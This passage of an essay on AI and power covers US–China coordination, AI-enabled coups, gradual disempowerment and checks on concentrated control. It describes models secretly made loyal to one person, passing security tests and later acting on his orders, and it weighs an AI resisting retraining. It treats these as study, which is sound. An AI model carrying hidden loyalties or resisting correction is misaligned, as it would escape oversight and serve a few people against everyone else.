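The United States and China have gone less far. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant even then to add new guardrails. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he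 did not say whether the incident channel was working.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general statement by Xi that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to check compliance, and without one, neither country could tell whether the other had involved a person at all. Bessent's wording would also be satisfied by an officer who approved each strike in two seconds.

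In the same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad. Such restrictions can reduce the number of actors able to train the most powerful models, which lowers the risk according to the arithmetic. But because the United States controls the restrictions and wants to stay ahead, they also give China a reason to make its own chips and to distrust American inspectors. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

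### How to tell whether coordination works

A few years without a catastrophe would prove little. If the yearly risk were 1%, there would still be a 90% chance of getting through ten years unharmed. Better evidence would come from occasions when keeping an agreement was expensive:

| Effort | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | Rivals slow down together and let outsiders check | One company slows down and the others take its customers |
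| Outside audits | A company delays a profitable model because of its auditor's findings | A company releases a model over its auditor's objections and loses nothing |
| US–China incident channel | A government reports an accident it could have hidden | A government learns of the other's accident from spies or the press |
| Human control of military AI | Each side can check that officers have time to refuse | Officers approve everything, or nobody can check |

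By early December 2026, the public record contained commitments and deadlines, but no clear case of one of these agreements making a company or government give up something it wanted.

Nuclear weapons show that coordination without a ruler can partly succeed. Only nine states have them, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. Nobody has used one in war since 1945. But the superpowers' arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads, and decades of negotiation did not remove the danger. Coordination was also easier because few groups could make the material for a bomb, but copying AI software is much easier than enriching uranium.

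If coordination over AI fails, a human institution with binding powers might still work, so the failure would not show that an AI should rule. Governments that cannot agree on inspections are also unlikely to agree to obey the same AI, so somebody would probably have to impose it on states that have nuclear weapons. A state that discovered the plan would have a strong reason to attack before the AI was ready, which is the type 2a danger that the AI ruler was supposed to remove.

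## Who gains power under each arrangement

Any advanced AI could gain power itself, or give it to the people who command it or the firms that supply it. A state that discovered a rival's plan for a ruling AI, for example, would fear both the AI and the people behind the plan. Anyone who prefers tools, services, advisers or markets to a ruling AI therefore has to ask who would gain power under that arrangement, and whether anyone else could take it back.

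### The AI, its commanders and its suppliers

| Arrangement | Most likely to gain power | Main danger | Main check | Can people reverse a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling AI | The AI, or whoever chose its aims | It pursues bad aims and nobody can overrule it | Getting its aims right in advance | Probably not |
| Tool AI | The people who command it | A small group no longer needs people who could refuse | Several bodies share control of the tool | Yes, until the group controls the courts and police |
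| Bounded services | The firms that supply the models | Everything depends on one or two firms | Several suppliers and a tested way to switch | Usually, but slowly and at a high cost |
| Adviser | The AI and its supplier | The council approves everything the AI recommends | Independent staff and random checks | Yes, while somebody still knows how to decide |
| Market agents | Wealthy people and the firms that supply agents | Bargains steadily favour one side | Secure legal rights and good agents for everyone | Easily for one deal, but not for a lasting shift in wealth |

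A ruling AI that works as planned takes power from its builders as well as from everyone else. But the builders choose its aims first, and they could include a permanent share for themselves or keep a secret way to change its instructions. If they kept secret control, they would rule using the AI as their tool. In either case, no outsider could correct a mistake.

An AI tool that only makes honest predictions gains no power itself, so the advantage goes to whoever asks the questions. A mayor planning an unlawful order could ask which officials would resist. His advantage would be much smaller if the opposition, the courts and the newspapers could use an equally good system.

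Bounded services may all run on one or two firms' models, as in the power-grid project. Suppose a city pays one firm £1 million a year for the models behind its services. A rival would charge the same, but switching would cost £3 million in new software and training. Over a five-year contract, the first firm could charge up to £600,000 a year more than the rival before the city would save money by leaving. The firm could also threaten to withdraw its models during a winter power shortage, which may matter more than the price.

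Such dependence can last a long time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of Britain's railways, where an 1846 law settled a dispute over track width. Even if another technology would have been better, a choice like this becomes hard to reverse because people have already spent money on it, built routines around it and need to fit in with everyone else.

If a council stops questioning its AI adviser's recommendations, power passes to the system and therefore to anyone who can change it, such as the agency that runs Albania's Diella. A supplier can influence the advice openly. Jedlička notes that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in keeping with Chinese rules, and that Elon Musk has publicly described his company's chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". If hundreds of councils took advice from one model, its developer's opinions could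 influence all of them, even though no voter chose that developer.

Bargaining through AI agents favours people who have more money or better agents, and the agents could also favour whoever pays their supplier. If a city's residents and firms made deals worth £2 billion a year through one company's agents, and the company shifted 1% of each deal's value to its premium customers, those customers would gain £20 million a year. Most people might not notice, since users of the weaker agents in Project Deal hardly noticed much larger differences. A court can cancel one unfair contract, but ten years of unfair contracts are harder to undo because the winners can spend their gains on lawyers and lobbying.

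### How a small group could seize power

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a government has needed many helpers, and the helpers could refuse. In March 1920, German nationalists and soldiers occupied Berlin, but civil servants would not carry out their orders, a general strike shut down the city, and the coup collapsed within a week.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. A leader who replaced soldiers, officials and workers with obedient AI could seize power alone or with a very small group.

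The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that someone's refusal will stop it. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces all but three of them, the chance is 0.95³, or about 86%. In practice, refusals aren't independent, because people watch what others do, and a coup that looks likely to succeed can win over most of an army. But a leader who needs only three helpers can still choose them much more carefully.

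Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or a military commander could openly replace people with AI that is loyal to him personally. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation, and he might not have to break a law until the last step. Somebody at an AI company could also secretly make its systems loyal to himself. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service and only later act on his orders. If these systems helped to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at developing weapons, planning, persuading or breaking into computers. They could use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

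Journalists and legislators can see a government replacing its soldiers with AI, unless it keeps the programme secret. A hidden loyalty in an AI model is harder to find, because inspectors would need both access to the model and methods good enough to detect what its builder had concealed. Exclusive access to the most capable systems may not look like wrongdoing, since companies test their best systems privately before releasing them.

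This argument is about future AI, and nobody has carried out such a coup. A coup still needs people to guard the parliament and arrest its members, and no government has machines that could do the work of a whole police force. But AI could weaken people's ability to refuse orders without replacing all of them. If it ran the payroll and the surveillance cameras, a mayor could use it to stop paying disobedient officials and quickly find out whom they were meeting.

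### When an AI should refuse

A perfectly obedient tool may concentrate power more than an AI that sometimes disobeys. Suppose a mayor tells the city's AI to leave one district's votes out of the count. An obedient system does it. If the system refuses unlawful orders, he has to find people who will do it by hand, and one of them may tell a newspaper.

But the system that refuses unlawful orders has some authority of its own, because it judges which orders are unlawful. Suppose the city gives it 10,000 orders a year, one of which is unlawful. If it has a 95% chance of refusing the unlawful one and wrongly refuses one lawful order in 1,000, it will refuse about 11 orders a year, about ten of them lawful. The city could tolerate these mistakes if officials could take a refusal to a judge the same day. During a flood, though, an order to enter homes without a warrant may be lawful, and people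 could die while officials wait for a ruling.

Developers need to be able to retrain an AI whose aims turn out to be wrong, but anyone who can retrain it can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. If the AI resisted retraining, it would be harder to misuse, but people could no longer correct its mistakes.

A reasonable compromise is for the AI to decline the order and say why, but never to lie, sabotage anything or prevent people from switching it off. People would then have to stop the mayor from changing the AI's rules. If any change required the consent of the developer, a court and an independent inspector, someone planning a coup would again need several people to cooperate.

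The number of different models matters too. A thousand soldiers may disagree about an order, but a thousand copies of one model will probably all obey it or all refuse. Anyone who found a way round the model's rules could use it on every copy at once.

Even an AI that reliably refuses to break the law cannot protect people from a bad law. If the mayor's party lawfully postpones an election for ten years, an AI that refuses only unlawful orders will help enforce the postponement. An AI that also refused lawful orders it considered unjust would be making political decisions, and if it ran every department, the council could govern only as the AI allowed. It should therefore refuse only a few specific kinds of order, such as orders to rig a vote, defy a court or imprison opponents without charge.

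### Losing influence without a seizure

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. In the US, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have been about 60% for over a century, so businesses have had to employ people and please them. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that wanted educated workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights.

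If AI did nearly all the work, institutions would no longer need people in these ways, and people would have less influence over them through money or strikes. The paper compares this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and so have less reason to listen to them, and they can use this income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

The same could happen to a city that gets 80% of its revenue from residents and 20% from data centres. If residents complain about a data centre's noise, the council has a financial reason to listen, because those residents might move away. If the proportions were reversed, the council would have more reason to please the data centre's owners.

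Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. But its government still taxes its citizens and needs them as workers and officials, so Norway is not evidence of what a state would do if it did not need its citizens.

Redistribution would keep people fed without restoring their influence. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, that income would come from a state that no longer depended on its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this solves an economic problem by relying more on a government with less reason to be trustworthy. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities even in a rich economy.

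The need for human labour may also have limited the spread of harmful ideas, because beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, praises this point. Once human labour is no longer needed, a culture can spread without keeping people productive or even alive.

All this would weaken an arrangement in which AI advises and people decide. A council could still reject a recommendation that harmed residents, but it would have less reason to if residents no longer paid for its services or staffed its offices. Residents could protect themselves by voting the councillors out, but if laws and budgets had become too complicated to follow without AI, voters would need a second AI to understand what the first had done.

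Markets would be affected too, because bargaining agents can offer only what their principals own. People's spending now makes up 70% of the American total. Suppose it doubled while all other spending grew twentyfold. People would be twice as rich, but their share of spending would fall to about 19%, so their wishes would have much less influence on what the economy produced. Rights might protect poor people better than money would, since a family with a right to clean air could still refuse to sell it. But the courts of a state that no longer needed the family would have to enforce that right.

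### Whether people would notice and resist

Some critics reply that people will own the AI. If wages disappeared, shareholders could live on profits and have AI invest for them as skilfully as it invested for anyone else. But many people own no shares, and small savers often cannot invest in a new company until much of its growth is over. Living on investments is also riskier than living on wages, because a person who loses their savings and has no other income may never recover. These are good reasons to expect wealth to gather in fewer hands, but they don't show that people as a whole would lose it to machines.

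Critics similarly argue that in politics, if AI systems do what their owners want, at least some people should stay in control. They think the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are about misaligned AI or about a few people gaining power over the rest. Supporters answer that an AI may faithfully serve a ministry or a company without serving any person in it. This is plausible for an official who can't change the system's instructions, but much less so for a minister who can and who notices he is losing control.

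Both sides can point to the British monarchy. Courts and tax collectors still act in the king's name although he decides almost nothing, so formal authority can outlast real authority by centuries. But English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II was deposed.

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or status also organise, and they may change the course of events long before they are powerless. They may act on a false prediction, just as customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European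 Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government closely controls AI and public debate about it.

He is right that the paper says little about resistance, beyond arguing that AI would help states predict and suppress unrest. But the writers in his examples could put pressure on the studios because the studios needed scripts. A strike by people AI has already replaced would not disrupt any work. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when the harm is still small and easy to dismiss. By then, as Jedlička points out, many other people may depend on AI companies for their living and want to defend them. National differences might also shrink if countries that kept people in charge fell behind in trade or war.

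### The case for concentrating control

Not everyone thinks that power over AI should be widely shared. In debates about AI safety in 2026, some participants argued that it might be less dangerous for one person or a small group to control an obedient superintelligence than for everyone to have one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI would let its users invent new weapons and build even better AI.
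2. If millions of people had it, defenders would have to prevail against every new weapon, while an attacker would need only one that worked.
3. Preventing such attacks would require watching everyone, which would concentrate power anyway.
4. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would lack the usual motives for cruelty. Past tyrants feared being overthrown, wanted their subjects' labour and land, and heard lies from frightened officials.
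5. Most people care at least a little about others, and generosity would cost such a ruler almost nothing.
6. Therefore concentrated control would probably turn out better than unrestricted access.

The fifth step is stronger than it may seem. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the ruler kept 99% of it, everyone else would still share ten times as much as the whole world produces today. The argument also counts against Drexler's hope that defence will keep up with attack. Its proponents would rather delay superintelligence, and they accept that concentrated control would be catastrophic under a sadist.

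Critics answer with Leopold II, who was a constitutional king in Belgium while he owned the Congo outright. He treated Belgians tolerably, but the Congolese had no power to restrain him, and his agents used terror to force them to collect rubber. Defenders reply that he did this for the rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need anyone's labour. But a ruler who doesn't need people also has no practical reason to keep them alive. American settlers had little need for the labour of Native Americans, and drove them off their land.

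Access to honest advice might not improve the ruler either. He could choose an AI that flattered him, as many rulers have chosen flattering courtiers, and if he got everything he wanted, he might have little reason to examine his values. The winner of a struggle for total power is also unlikely to be an average person. Even a 5% chance of a cruel ruler would be far worse than a 5% chance of electing a cruel president, because voters can remove a president after a few years.

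The argument supports withholding unrestricted superintelligence from the public more strongly than it supports giving one person control of it. Many people could use a powerful AI that refused to help anyone make weapons and whose restrictions no single person could change. AI companies already offer something like this, except that each company sets its own restrictions. Sharing the power to set them among several institutions would be difficult, but it would address the danger of proliferation without requiring everyone to trust one ruler for ever.

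### Keeping power divided

Most proposed checks make important actions depend on several people or organisations again. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A city could use one firm's model to send out police patrols and another's to monitor the orders, so that a hidden loyalty in one model would not control both the patrols and the monitoring. The suppliers would have to be properly separate, because two companies that adapt the same underlying model could share a hidden loyalty, and two that rent computers from the same firm could both lose service at once. The city could make switching suppliers realistic by keeping its records in a form any supplier could use and running its services on the rival system for one week a year.

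A country could also own data centres and run its own models, perhaps with its universities. If these models could do most of the city's work nearly as well as a private supplier's, the supplier's threat to withdraw would be much weaker. But public ownership also gives ministers more power, which is dangerous if a minister is planning a coup. Courts, legislators, auditors and opposition parties would therefore need access that ministers could not cut off. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several groups.

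Legislators could ban police and military AI that answers to a single person, and require governments to publish how many officials and soldiers AI has replaced. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A city could also keep enough police officers that nobody could enforce a state of emergency without them. At £60,000 each, 200 officers would cost £12 million a year. Like haulage staff who can plan routes without AI, they would look wasteful in an ordinary year, so the law would have to protect their jobs from budget cuts.

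Limits built into AI models would support legal limits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write rules against helping anyone seize power, test whether their models follow them, and search for secret loyalties. Inspectors would have to examine the copy of the model that the police used, because a developer could show them a different copy with no secret loyalties. Legal limits alone may fail if a ruler ignores the courts, and a company can remove limits that exist only in its model whenever it likes.

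These checks would work better against a coup than against a slow loss of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the slow loss. Courts, auditors and legislatures can restrain a mayor who breaks the law, but they could also neglect the public if they no longer needed its taxes or its work. Legislators therefore have the most reason to pass such limits while they still depend on the people the limits would protect.
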